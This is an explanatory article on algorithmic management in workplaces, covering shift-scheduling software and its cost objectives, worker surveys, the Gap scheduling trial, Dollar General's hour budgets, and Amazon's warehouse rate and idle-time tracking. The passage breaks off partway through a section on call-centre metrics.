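# Workers' resistance to algorithmic management: AI scheduling and performance tracking that serve managers rather than staff

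## What algorithmic management is and whose goals it serves

Algorithmic management is the use of software to automate, wholly or partly, managers' work of allocating tasks, setting schedules, and monitoring and evaluating staff. Examples include a supermarket program that turns a sales forecast into next week's shifts, handheld scanners that time each item a warehouse worker picks, and a delivery app that chooses which courier to offer an order. The term covers both software that uses machine learning and simpler programs that are closer to a spreadsheet with rules.

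*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a study of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The term covered "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the rules and institutions that support them in practice. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' online forums and 132 of the companies' blog posts and notices. They found that three features of the apps matched three roles of a human manager. The apps made decisions by sending each ride request to a driver, usually the closest, who had 15 seconds to accept. A map gave drivers information by colouring the areas where high demand had pushed up fares. The apps evaluated drivers by passengers' star ratings and a count of accepted requests, and drivers with low numbers could lose access. These tools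 let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. The sample was small and 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time, so the study is better evidence of how the apps manage drivers than of how drivers in general fare under them.

Those drivers were independent contractors, and the term at first applied mainly to app-based work. It now covers ordinary employment too. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, finds that the tools are most common in finance, information and communications, and transport.

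### The six functions

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on such software across many kinds of workplace and groups employers' uses of it into six functions. Two direct work, two evaluate it and two discipline workers.

Software directs workers by *restricting* and *recommending*. Restricting means showing workers only some information or allowing only some actions. Food-delivery apps let couriers choose only from the shifts and orders displayed, and the couriers did not fully know what the apps left out. In one hospital, software limited pharmacy assistants' requests to load a stock-handling robot in real time. This benefited patients waiting for prescriptions but made the assistants' work more intense. Recommending leaves the choice formally with the worker but steers it. A retail technology company analysed the results of its fashion buyers'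 past decisions to suggest more profitable ones. At Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. The software moved such messages up the queue, and the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

Managers use algorithms to evaluate workers by *recording* and *rating* them. In a large warehouse, handheld scanners logged lateness and searches in the wrong bin, turned the log into a score for each worker, and alerted a manager when someone's score stayed low. One company rated each contractor with a single number that combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients with a record of budgets and deadlines met. Contractors with higher numbers got better access to new projects.

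The disciplinary functions are *replacing* and *rewarding*. Ride-hailing platforms cut off drivers whose ratings fell too low, and the freelance marketplace Upwork closed the accounts of people who kept submitting proposals without winning work. Rewards can be money, better assignments or a game. One employer presented sales work as a basketball game on large screens, counting a call to a promising customer as a layup and a cold call as a jump shot.

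Kellogg and colleagues took the headings of direction, evaluation and discipline from the economist Richard Edwards, who in 1979 described control at work as "contested terrain". Employers buy workers' time but still have to obtain effort, so managers devise systems that specify tasks, check results, and punish or reward. Workers defend their autonomy against each new system, and sometimes succeed in changing it. On assembly lines, workers sabotaged machines, held back effort together and made private spaces in bathrooms and corridors. Later, under company rulebooks, they turned to cynicism, workarounds and compliance on paper. On this view, software is the latest of these systems. It collects more kinds of data than a foreman could, evaluates workers immediately, and is harder to challenge, partly because employers keep its workings secret and partly because even specialists cannot fully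 interpret some machine-learning models.

If Edwards is right, better training will not end resistance to a scheduling program. But his theory assumes that employers and workers are in conflict, so it cannot by itself explain why some systems provoke much less conflict than others. Kellogg and colleagues report research suggesting that the employer's choices matter. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers competed so hard for each task that they had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory offered similar tasks but organised them like an assembly line and limited how much each worker took on, and its workers could choose their hours more freely. Some Uber drivers also told researchers that the app gave them autonomy.

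### Head office, floor managers and frontline workers

Edwards describes two sides, management and workers. In a chain of shops or warehouses, management is itself split between head office and floor managers, and much of the trouble with algorithmic management starts with that split. Head office buys or builds the system and chooses its objective function, the quantity the software minimises or maximises, such as labour cost. The floor manager receives the system's recommendations and answers for local results. The system sets or measures the frontline worker's shifts, tasks or pace.

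Head office, floor managers and workers want different things from a weekly schedule. Head office generally wants paid hours to follow customer demand as closely as possible at every site, because small savings add up. Kellogg and colleagues report that the parcel company UPS valued saving one minute per driver per day at almost $15 million. A floor manager wants enough people on the shift, including someone who can cope when a delivery is late or a cashier calls in sick, and wants them not to quit. The worker needs enough hours to live on, at times known in advance that fit around classes, children or a second job. Many of the drivers in the 2015 study took the work because they could decide when and where to do it.

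The goals of head office, floor managers and staff overlap a good deal. On an understaffed Saturday, head office loses sales, the floor manager takes the complaints and the staff are rushed, so a forecast that puts a fourth person on the tills helps all three. Their interests conflict over spare staff. Suppose four people are scheduled for a quiet Tuesday, but the forecast shows that three can do the work. Sending one home saves head office an afternoon's wages, takes away the floor manager's margin for error, and costs the worker an afternoon's pay. All three may want to avoid understaffing but disagree about how many people that takes.

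Head office, floor managers and workers want different things from a performance score. Head office wants to compare people it never sees across hundreds of sites. The floor manager wants to know who is struggling and why, and has little use for a score that drives out a good worker for spending the morning training a new one. The worker wants credit for the whole job, including the parts a scanner cannot record, and a way to correct mistakes in the score.

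Managers and staff have some common ground here too, most obviously in safety. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, gives the example of hotel housekeepers who carry location trackers with panic buttons in case of assault. The same trackers could also show managers how long each housekeeper spends on a room. The American workers surveyed were divided about how their organisations used such technology. While 42% agreed that it was used to protect health and safety, 38% said it was used to recognise good work, 31% to discipline people and 18% to discourage workers from discussing problems.

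Software that makes extra work for one group and benefits another has a long record of disappointing its buyers. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) examined programs for "computer-supported cooperative work", which a whole group has to use together. The simplest case was the automatic meeting scheduler. A manager listed the people to invite, and the program searched their electronic calendars for a time when all were free. Managers with secretaries kept electronic calendars, but most of their subordinates did not, so the program treated the subordinates' every hour as free and booked meetings that clashed with their other commitments. The scheduler benefited the person who called the meeting but required everyone else to do the extra work of keeping a calendar.

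Grudin argues that companies built such programs because the managers who approve software rely on intuition. They readily see what would help someone like themselves but underestimate the work it creates for others, which leaves the program open to "neglect or sabotage". The best remedy, in Grudin's view, is to ensure that everyone who has to use the program benefits directly, and to cut the extra work or reward people for doing it. Consulting users is one way to find out what would benefit them, and Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consultation improved job quality without reducing productivity.

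The parallel with algorithmic management is close but not exact. Grudin's office staff could leave their calendars blank with little risk of dismissal, but a warehouse worker cannot decline to carry the scanner. Grudin noted that organisations will retrain, transfer or dismiss people to make a large computer system succeed, but not for one minor program. Shift scheduling and warehouse tracking belong with the large systems, so they are unlikely to fail through disuse. Their weak points are the accuracy of the data people enter and the weight people give to the output.

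### How common the tools are

Surveys since 2024 put the reach of algorithmic management anywhere from a tenth of employees to nine-tenths of firms, depending on who answers and what counts as algorithmic management. Two of them questioned employers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed mid-level managers and published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveyed small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies, the band just below the largest, and The Brussels Times reported the findings in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

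Other studies surveyed workers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) is based on the AIM-WORK survey, which polled people by mobile phone in all 27 EU states. Eurofound used its own European Working Conditions Survey of 2024. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) presents two US surveys together, Hertel-Fernandez's from July 2024 and the American Job Quality Survey from early 2025.

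| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, published February 2025 | Over 6,000 managers in six countries | Firm has at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | US 90%; average of France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79%; Japan 40% |
| Eurobarometer, October 2026 | EU small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms | Firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
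| AIM-WORK, late 2024 to early 2025 | 70,316 people in the EU | Automatic allocation of working time | 24% |
| | | Digital monitoring of working hours | 37% |
| Eurofound, 2024 data | EU employees | A program monitors performance | 19% |
| | | A program allocates tasks | 18% |
| | | A program determines working hours | 10% |
| Hertel-Fernandez, July 2024 | 1,273 US workers | Any electronic monitoring | 69% |
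| | | Automated schedules or tasks, at least some of the time | 40% |
| American Job Quality Survey, January to February 2025 | 18,429 US adults in paid work | Technology monitors work performance, at least "a little" | 42% |

Managers report the tools their firm uses, while workers report the tools they notice. A company with 2,000 staff that tracks only its 50 van drivers is an adopter in the OECD's count, though 1,950 of its employees could truthfully say that nobody tracks them. Workers may also not know about tools that do track them, since, as Hertel-Fernandez points out, most employers have no duty to disclose them, and some workers may suspect software that does not exist. In the American Job Quality Survey, 17% of employees were not sure whether technology monitored them. Union members report more monitoring than other workers (85% against 64%). This may be because employers monitor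 them more, or only because their contracts make them better informed. In a 2025 survey, 38% of union members said that their contract had a clause on such tools.

Differences in definition widen the gap. The OECD counts software that merely collects data about workers, so a firm can count as an adopter just for recording working time electronically. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* attributes the high totals to this broad definition. Tools that evaluate workers are much less common, used by 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. But the broad definition does not fully explain the US figure, since more than three-quarters of the US managers said that their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools.

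The Eurobarometer's 42%, by contrast, may overstate how common algorithmic management is, because it includes uses that have little to do with managing staff. The most common use was customer service, mentioned by 47% of the user firms. Of those firms, 36% used the tools to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. These are roughly 15% and 13% of all the companies in the survey, much closer to what employees told Eurofound. Most user firms called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automate decisions. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, nearly half of the employers distrust AI for staffing decisions. The survey also leaves out the largest companies, where the tools are probably most common. In the United States, 88% of workers in organisations of 1,000 or more report some monitoring, against 43% in those with fewer than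 ten.

Two surveys of workers in the same countries at nearly the same time gave different estimates of how common algorithmic scheduling is. AIM-WORK finds that software allocates working time for 24% of EU workers, while Eurofound finds that a program determines the hours of 10% of employees. The questions were worded differently, and one survey was done by telephone and the other face to face, but neither difference obviously explains why one figure is more than twice the other. The safest reading is that somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of European workers have their hours set at least partly by software.

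Exposure to algorithmic management is uneven. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 52% of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers reported automated scheduling, compared with 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez traces the gap to the occupations and industries in which they work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues estimate that about 2% of EU workers are subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. Another 7%, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, are subject to both physical tracking and software that directs their work. People who work remotely through online platforms face far more monitoring. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey in which three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

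### What managers say they gain, and what worries them

The employers' case rests partly on managers' own experience. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use the tools said that their decisions had improved, and they credited more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. They also tended to report greater satisfaction with their own jobs. These are perceptions, which the survey did not check against measures such as turnover or sales. Advocates often promise that the tools reduce bias. American managers commonly thought they did, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase in bias.

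Nearly two-thirds of the same managers had at least one worry. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. Responsibility is hard to assign when head office chose the objective, a vendor may have written the code, and the floor manager put up the schedule. In addition, 27% could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. Worry was most widespread in the United States, where firms use the most tools. Nearly nine in ten managers said their firm had some safeguard in place, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, though the OECD acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well these work.

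Firms that had not adopted the tools most often gave cost as the reason. In France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain the next most common reason was resistance from staff.

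## How scheduling software weighs labour cost against workers' time

Shift-scheduling software forecasts how busy a shop will be, works out how many people the shop needs, and searches for the cheapest set of shifts that supplies them. The schedule depends heavily on what head office has set the software to count as a cost.

### From sales forecast to weekly schedule

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how retail chains usually build a schedule. To plan week 20, for example, the finance department looks up the store's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of last year, and a program adjusts them for trends in the business and the weather. A second formula converts the forecast into hours of labour. Those hours, spread over the day, become a staffing requirement, such as three people on the shop floor from noon to two.

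The program then divides the requirement into shifts, choosing when each one starts, how long it lasts and where the breaks fall, within the limits of labour law. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) calls this shift scheduling and dates the problem to a 1954 paper by Edie. Deciding which days each person works is a separate problem called days-off scheduling, and solving both together is called tour scheduling.

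In the last step, the program assigns workers to shifts. It can schedule people only when they have said they are available, and it has to respect minimum and maximum hours and legal limits. Full-time staff usually get their shifts first. Part-timers share the remaining hours, and because they have generally offered more hours than the store needs, many get a few hours each.

Workers can usually rule out certain hours, such as Tuesday evenings, but they cannot choose which of their remaining hours the program uses. The schedule also affects their availability. At the clothing retailer Gap, where Williams and colleagues did their research, 49% of the part-timers surveyed had a second job, and managers who asked people to stay late had to compete with the other employer. Short hours push people into second jobs, which reduce their availability, and the store then needs more people on short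 hours. A program that treats availability as fixed does not account for this cycle.

### What the program minimises

The standard model is short. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) sets it out as minimising total staffing cost, provided that every shift has enough people and every employee's number of shifts stays between a minimum and a maximum. A slightly fuller version allows shifts of different lengths and lets the program leave gaps at a price:

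$$\min \;\; \sum_{e}\sum_{s} w\,h_s\,x_{es} \;+\; p\sum_{t} u_t$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e}\sum_{s} a_{st}\,x_{es} + u_t \;\ge\; d_t \quad \text{for every hour } t$$

Here $x_{es}$ is 1 if employee $e$ works shift $s$ and 0 if not, $h_s$ is the length of the shift in hours, and $w$ is the hourly wage. For each hour $t$ of the day, $d_t$ is the number of people the shop needs, $a_{st}$ is 1 if shift $s$ covers that hour and 0 if not, and $u_t$ is the number of people missing. The penalty for being one person short for one hour is $p$. Other constraints set $x_{es}$ to 0 when the employee is unavailable and keep each person's hours within the limits.

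If head office sets the hourly understaffing penalty $p$ below the hourly wage, the cheapest schedule includes only the hours it has guaranteed to staff, if any. Suppose the shortest shift the company allows is four hours and the shop is one person short for two hours. Filling the gap costs four hours' wages and saves two hours' penalty, so the program fills it only if $p$ is more than twice the wage.

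Both terms in the first line are costs to the shop. The constraints do protect workers, but a constraint only permits a schedule or forbids it. Among the permitted schedules, the program has no reason to prefer one that is easier on the staff. To change that, somebody has to add a term, for example

$$k\sum_{e}\sum_{s} x_{es}$$

where $k$ is what one journey to work and back costs a worker. The mathematics is no obstacle. *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) puts a penalty on every adjustment to a nurse's schedule alongside the costs of having too few or too many nurses on duty, and caps the number of weekends each nurse works.

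A small example shows how much the extra term can matter. A shop pays $15 an hour and needs three people from 12 to 2, one from 2 to 4, and three from 4 to 6. It could schedule one person for all six hours and four others for two hours each, two starting at noon and two at four, or it could schedule three people for all six hours.

| Plan | Paid hours | Wages | Journeys | Wages plus journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
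| One six-hour shift, four two-hour shifts | 14 | $210 | 5 | $210 + 5*k* |
| Three six-hour shifts | 18 | $270 | 3 | $270 + 3*k* |

The second plan costs $60 more in wages and saves two journeys, so it is cheaper overall if each journey costs a worker more than $30. That is a lot for a shop job, and it equals the pay for a two-hour shift, so a worker with such a journey would gain nothing by coming in. But the second plan has two spare people between 2 and 4, who can unpack stock or tidy the shelves. If that work is worth $30 to the shop, the threshold falls to $15. A $5 return fare and an hour's travel, valued at the hourly wage, come to $20, so the second plan would then be cheaper overall.

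Software that counts only wages picks the first plan regardless of what the journeys cost. It would rate seven separate two-hour shifts equally well, because they also cost $210, even though they take seven journeys.

Besides travel, workers bear the cost of unpredictable schedules. In *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (2025), Farkas studied the records of nearly 1 million employees at thousands of small US food, drink and retail businesses and found that unpredictable schedules were widespread, so the problem is not limited to big chains. The sociologists Schneider and Harknett used Facebook to survey workers at the 80 largest US retailers. According to Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules*, a worker whose employer had cancelled a shift had a 65% chance of psychological distress, against 45%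 for a similar worker with no cancellation. This is a correlation, and stores that cancel shifts may be worse places to work in other ways too.

Leaving these costs out makes sense for head office. In the example, the shop pays $60 more for the second plan, or $30 more after allowing for the useful work, while the workers get the longer shifts and save the travel. A company that cares only about profit would add the extra term only if a law or union contract made it pay, as some US cities' fair workweek laws do for late schedule changes, or if the workers' costs hurt the company through lateness, resignations or poor service.

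### Hours that follow sales at Dollar General

Head office sets the number of hours a store can use long before a program chooses between two plans for an afternoon. Vargas (2021), in *Consumer Redlining and the Reproduction of Inequality at Dollar General*, describes how this works at a US discount chain with more than 16,000 stores. Vargas, a sociologist, worked for six months as a part-time sales associate in one store at $7.75 an hour without telling the company about the research. Vargas also visited the 18 other stores in the district and interviewed 50 employees.

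A program called Atlas calculated how many staff hours each Dollar General store could use per week and produced a schedule to match. Store managers were not sure how it calculated the hours, but they agreed that sales mattered most. One input to its forecast was the "average basket", the amount a typical customer spends per visit.

Sales are an unreliable measure of workload when customers have little money. Suppose two stores each take $8,000 a day, one from 400 customers and the other from 800 spending half as much each. A formula based on sales gives both stores the same staff hours, although the second has twice as many people to serve. Vargas's store was in a neighbourhood where about 90% of residents earned less than $10,000 a year. At the start of the month, when benefits arrived, a single cashier could take $7,000 to $8,000 in a shift, yet upper management kept refusing the store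 manager's requests for a second cashier.

The schedule went up on Thursday for a week that began on Saturday, and it kept changing after that. District managers phoned to have hours cut. Vargas averaged 24.5 hours a week, but the total ranged from 18 to 40. On some winter mornings Vargas arrived for a 6 a.m. shift to find the store locked because the schedule had changed. Store managers risked sanctions if they used more hours than Atlas allowed, so they worked the missing shifts themselves. They were the only salaried employees in their stores. A salaried manager's extra hours add nothing to the wage bill, so a program that minimises hourly wages can leave shifts for managers to cover.

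Customers also suffered. In the company's own survey, Vargas's store scored 22.2% for satisfaction, against a district average of 54.2%. The three stores with the lowest scores were in the neighbourhoods with the largest share of Black residents, a pattern Vargas calls "consumer redlining". The formula may also reinforce itself. Williams and colleagues argue that when a retailer cuts staff and loses sales, it bases the next year's hours on those lower sales.

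Vargas documents working conditions in detail but never saw the formula, so the evidence on it is weaker. A district manager said that regional directors could approve extra hours for a store, so people as well as Atlas shaped the budgets. The store had no car park and a crumbling floor, which would have hurt its scores under any schedule. The study also does not show that race entered the calculation, since a formula based on sales would give stores in poor neighbourhoods too few hours anyway. Dollar General also has a commercial reason to tie hours to sales, because it competes on price. A corporate manager told Vargas that the company's showcase store in Tennessee ran at a loss because of the payroll needed to maintain its appearance.

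### The Gap experiment

Gap let researchers test whether steadier schedules would cost it money. From November 2015 to August 2016, 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago changed how they scheduled staff, and the other nine did not. The researchers matched stores on headcount and sales and randomly assigned 25 of them to one of the two groups. The other three had already tried out the changes and stayed in the group that changed its scheduling.

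Managers in the 19 stores agreed, as far as business allowed, to set standard start and end times for shifts, try to give each person the same days and times every week, and offer a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours. Staff also got a phone app for swapping shifts without going through a manager. In 13 of the stores, Gap paid for extra staff hours from outside the store's budget at times when the researchers' analysis suggested that more people would raise sales. The scheduling software did not change, and managers often overrode it to make the new arrangements work.

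*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the trial, reports that productivity (sales per hour of labour) rose by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and labour down 1.8%. These figures compare all the treated stores with all the others, whether or not their managers followed through. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports a 16.4% rise in productivity from models that account for how far stores complied, but these models need more assumptions. The researchers' 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7%, so the size of the sales effect depends on the method, although both estimates are well above zero.

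The researchers mostly point to costs that a wage-only objective leaves out. Staff on steady shifts learned the routines and turned more visitors into buyers. Fewer people arrived late, partly because they could take the same bus every day, and the store paid less for colleagues to stay on and cover. Overall turnover did not change, but fewer experienced staff left. Some managers also saved time. One in a medium-sized store said that writing the schedule took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

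Workers gained less than the headline suggests. With the changes in force, 41% of shifts still started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46% without them. Three-quarters of staff in the treated stores said they had some say over which days they worked, against 66% elsewhere. The average associate did not get more hours, though about half of part-timers wanted them. Equitable Growth attributes the labour saving to better punctuality, not shorter schedules. But Williams and colleagues found that associates' schedules averaged 16.6 hours a week with the changes and 17.7 without, so some of the saving may have come out of workers' pay.

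The trial shows that Gap could have both steadier shifts and higher productivity. This is strong evidence against the common view in retail that fluctuating demand makes unstable hours unavoidable. The trial does not show that stability and productivity never conflict, and the researchers themselves assume there is a "sweet spot" beyond which more stability would cost more than it brings in. In the shop example, the second plan costs $60 a day more. Steady staff would have to make up that full amount for the plan to pay for itself, and the Gap results do not show that they would.

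The trial also introduced all five changes together, so their separate effects cannot be determined. Extra staff at busy times might have raised sales even if schedules had become no more stable. The trial covered only 28 stores, whose managers had volunteered, and the researchers measured sales and hours but not the cost of the managers' time. Because managers made the schedules steadier by hand, the trial is only indirect evidence of what a program with a stability term would achieve.

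The trial also did not test advance notice. Just before it began, Gap had told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started, so the nine comparison stores had those improvements too. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* argues that the trial therefore understates how much workers' sleep could improve where schedules are worse.

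Williams and colleagues explain why Gap had not already adopted steadier schedules, if they are profitable. Labour makes up an estimated 85% of the costs a store can control, and a cut in hours appears in the accounts at once, but nothing records a customer who leaves without finding the right size. They also report that some people at headquarters attributed store managers' complaints about the software to "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had encouraged. When the study ended, Gap shortened its notice from two weeks to ten days everywhere except in the stores that San Francisco's law covered.

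### Why earlier posting was not enough

Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in Gap stores' payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11. Another had to change the window display three times in a week because promotions kept changing. A third got four days' notice of a visit by company leaders and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Managers often learned of these changes after publishing the schedule, so even perfect scheduling software would have planned for the wrong staffing needs.

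Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes an experiment at another US women's clothing chain that ran into the same problem. Lambert, Henly, Schoeny and Jarpe randomly chose some of the chain's stores to post four weeks of schedules at the start of each month, while the others kept posting one week at a time, a few days ahead. Managers in the first group posted earlier, and many came to like it. But in a survey at the end, workers in the two groups rated the predictability of their schedules about the same.

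Even with a schedule posted once a month, workers had only a few days' notice of its first shifts. Managers could also change a schedule after posting it, and often did. Headquarters told them late about sales and deliveries, sometimes sent the month's budget of hours late, and allowed them no paid time for scheduling. High turnover made things worse. One manager typed "new hire" into the schedule, hoping to have found somebody by that week, then had to rework it around the new person's availability.

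An early schedule is useful to a worker only if it doesn't change later. Posting it early does not discourage later changes, but a penalty on each change, like the one in the nurse model, does. Headquarters would still be free to reschedule a promotion, unless the penalty fell on the department that rescheduled it.

### How much turnover depends on schedules

How much unstable schedules increase resignations seems to vary a great deal from one chain to the next. *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) reports on a study of 280 million shifts that 1.3 million people worked at 20 large US retail chains. Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon also described the study in a 2025 working paper. The scheduling systems recorded when managers posted each shift, whether it changed and whether managers granted requests, so the data do not depend on workers' memories. The researchers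 tested 166 measures of schedule quality with LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the few variables that best predict who leaves.

Chains that gave two or three weeks' notice lost about 5% of their staff each month, and those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. Chains that gave long notice and approved a high share of requested changes had almost half the turnover of less flexible ones. There were large exceptions, though. One chain lost under 4% a month with 12 days' notice, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice that share. The chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of requests.

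The factors that mattered also differed among workers. Part-timers and newer staff left more often after short rests between shifts, long runs of consecutive days or erratic start times. Full-time and long-serving staff responded more to whether they were treated like their colleagues. On this evidence, a chain that wanted to put a price on bad schedules would need several prices, estimated store by store. Gallino and Apaolaza know of no retailer that has done this, although nearly all hold the data.

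These predictions do not prove cause. A chain that posts schedules three weeks ahead may also pay better or train its managers better, and the regression cannot fully separate the effects of scheduling from those of pay and training. Gallino and Apaolaza say that better scheduling adds nothing to costs, which is true of posting a schedule earlier but not of the second plan in the shop example. At two of the 20 chains, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover, so resignations would give head office there little reason to count workers' time, however hard the schedules are on the people who work them.

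## How performance tracking turns work into a score

Scheduling software sets the hours people work, and tracking software measures what they do in those hours. The process is much the same in a warehouse and a call centre. A scanner, headset or keyboard logs each event and its time. The software divides the number of events by the hours worked to get a rate, compares it with a target or with colleagues' rates, and flags anyone who falls short. A floor manager then speaks to that person, who may get a warning, lose a bonus or eventually lose their job. A high score may earn a bonus or a place at the top of a league table.

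The result depends on which events count, which hours go into the division, where the target sits and which excuses the floor manager accepts.

### Rates and idle time at Amazon

Much of the public detail about Amazon's system comes from an 18-month investigation led by Senator Bernie Sanders. The majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee interviewed 135 current and former workers, obtained 285 documents from the company, and published the results in December 2024. Amazon called the findings selective and outdated, and pointed out that it has more than 800,000 workers in the United States. The interviews are not evidence of how common any experience is, but the definitions of idle time and the rules on discipline come from letters that Amazon's lawyers sent to the committee.

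| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Up to 450 items an hour for picking, and 600 packages an hour at a heat-sealing machine |
| Takt time | Average seconds between one scan and the next | 7 seconds for one worker, 13 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged out of the workstation without a valid reason, once it adds up to 30 minutes, or time logged in but inactive | 48 minutes in one morning |
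| Time off task | Logged when unknown idle time passes one hour in a shift | |

A rate of 600 packages an hour means one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. The worker with the 13-second target told committee staff that time spent stretching, using the restroom or waiting out a machine fault counted against the average.

Amazon has changed its definition of time off task. In 2020 it told US senators that the clock started after five unplanned minutes between scans, while the newer threshold is an hour of unknown idle time. A worker can still get a warning for less than an hour. On 22 December 2023 a manager questioned an employee about 48 minutes of unknown idle time. The employee said they had needed the restroom several times in the million-square-foot warehouse. The manager exempted 14 minutes for the walks there and back and issued a first written warning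 for the other 34.

Amazon handles slow work separately. Each week it compares entry-level workers who have at least 160 hours' experience with colleagues doing the same job at the same site, and it may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though the company says this is very rare. In 2020 the rule applied only to workers who were in the slowest 5% and also worked at half the expected rate or less. Committee staff could not establish whether that second condition is still in force. Without it, some workers are always at risk of discipline, however fast the whole team works.

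Amazon says that it has no fixed quotas and that its expectations follow what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, so the great majority of workers already meet them. Employees can look up their own figures at any time. Committee staff call the denial a word game, since they saw expected rates on a warehouse whiteboard and in the software that managers use to check on staff. The target does change, so "fixed" is wrong, but on any given day a worker has to reach a specific number. Comparing workers with one another has the advantage of lowering the standard when the work gets harder for everyone, but it also means that workers gain no security by all speeding up. If every picker works 10% faster, the same people are still the slowest 5%.

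Performance tracking also puts pressure on floor managers. At several sites, a program called Apollo lists the checks junior managers must carry out on slow workers. For one job, the manager must judge whether the worker reads the screen in under a second. A dashboard compares each site's results with goals from Amazon's corporate systems, and managers have to explain any shortfall to regional leaders. One junior manager worried that a slow worker might just be having a bad day, but said her superiors blamed missed checks for poor results.

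### The jammed conveyor

Suppose a picker handles 300 items in four hours against a target of 80 an hour. The software divides 300 by 4, gets a rate of 75 and flags the picker. But a conveyor jam left the picker with nothing to pick for 30 minutes. Over the remaining three and a half hours, the rate was 300 ÷ 3.5 = 85.7, about 7% above the target. To avoid the flag, the picker would have had to handle 320 items in that time, or 91.4 an hour.

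Both rates are calculated correctly from accurate scans, but using the first one to judge the picker is a mistake. This is decontextualisation, which means judging recorded behaviour without the circumstances that explain it. More accurate scanners would not prevent it, because the software needs a record of the jam and a rule that excludes those 30 minutes from the calculation.

Ranking workers against each other only sometimes accounts for slowdowns they didn't cause. If a jam stops the whole warehouse, everyone's rate falls and the ranking hardly changes, but if it stops one line, the people on that line drop towards the bottom.

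The same half hour could also count against the picker as idle time. Amazon's definition excludes time with a valid reason, so a jam should not count, but somebody has to establish the reason. A worker at one warehouse told committee staff that conveyors broke down all the time and managers stopped by to talk, and that these interruptions used up the 30 minutes allowed in a ten-hour shift. Managers may also raise idle time late. In two cases in Amazon's disciplinary records, the manager took more than ten days to tell the worker. The worker then has to explain a particular half hour from memory, so some keep a notebook or a timer. According to The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021), Amazon's computers attributed drops in productivity to the worker by default.

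A conveyor jam should be one of the easier circumstances to take into account. One of Amazon's management spreadsheets calculates to the minute how long packages sit idle, and a stopped conveyor would probably show up there. Differences in the work itself are harder to correct for. One packer had 37 seconds to assemble and fill each box, whether the order contained one item or 20. A fair target would need an estimate of how long each kind of order takes.

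### Handling time and adherence in call centres

Managers have tracked call-centre staff closely for decades, and Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* reviews more than 20 years of research on the practice in Europe. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 22 people in the UK about this tracking in 2022 and early 2023, at the telecoms company BT and at Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other firms. They also interviewed 12 Teleperformance workers in Greece.

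At BT the main measure was average handling time, which covers the call and the work needed before the next one. BT also timed each part separately. One interviewee described an older adviser who listened to the customer first and only then started on the paperwork. His cases took longer than the target allowed, and the company eventually managed him out. Other targets made calls longer, because even an adviser who knew nearly every procedure had to follow the compulsory scripts. Another adviser said that a list of 10 or 11 targets could grow to 14, 15 or 16.

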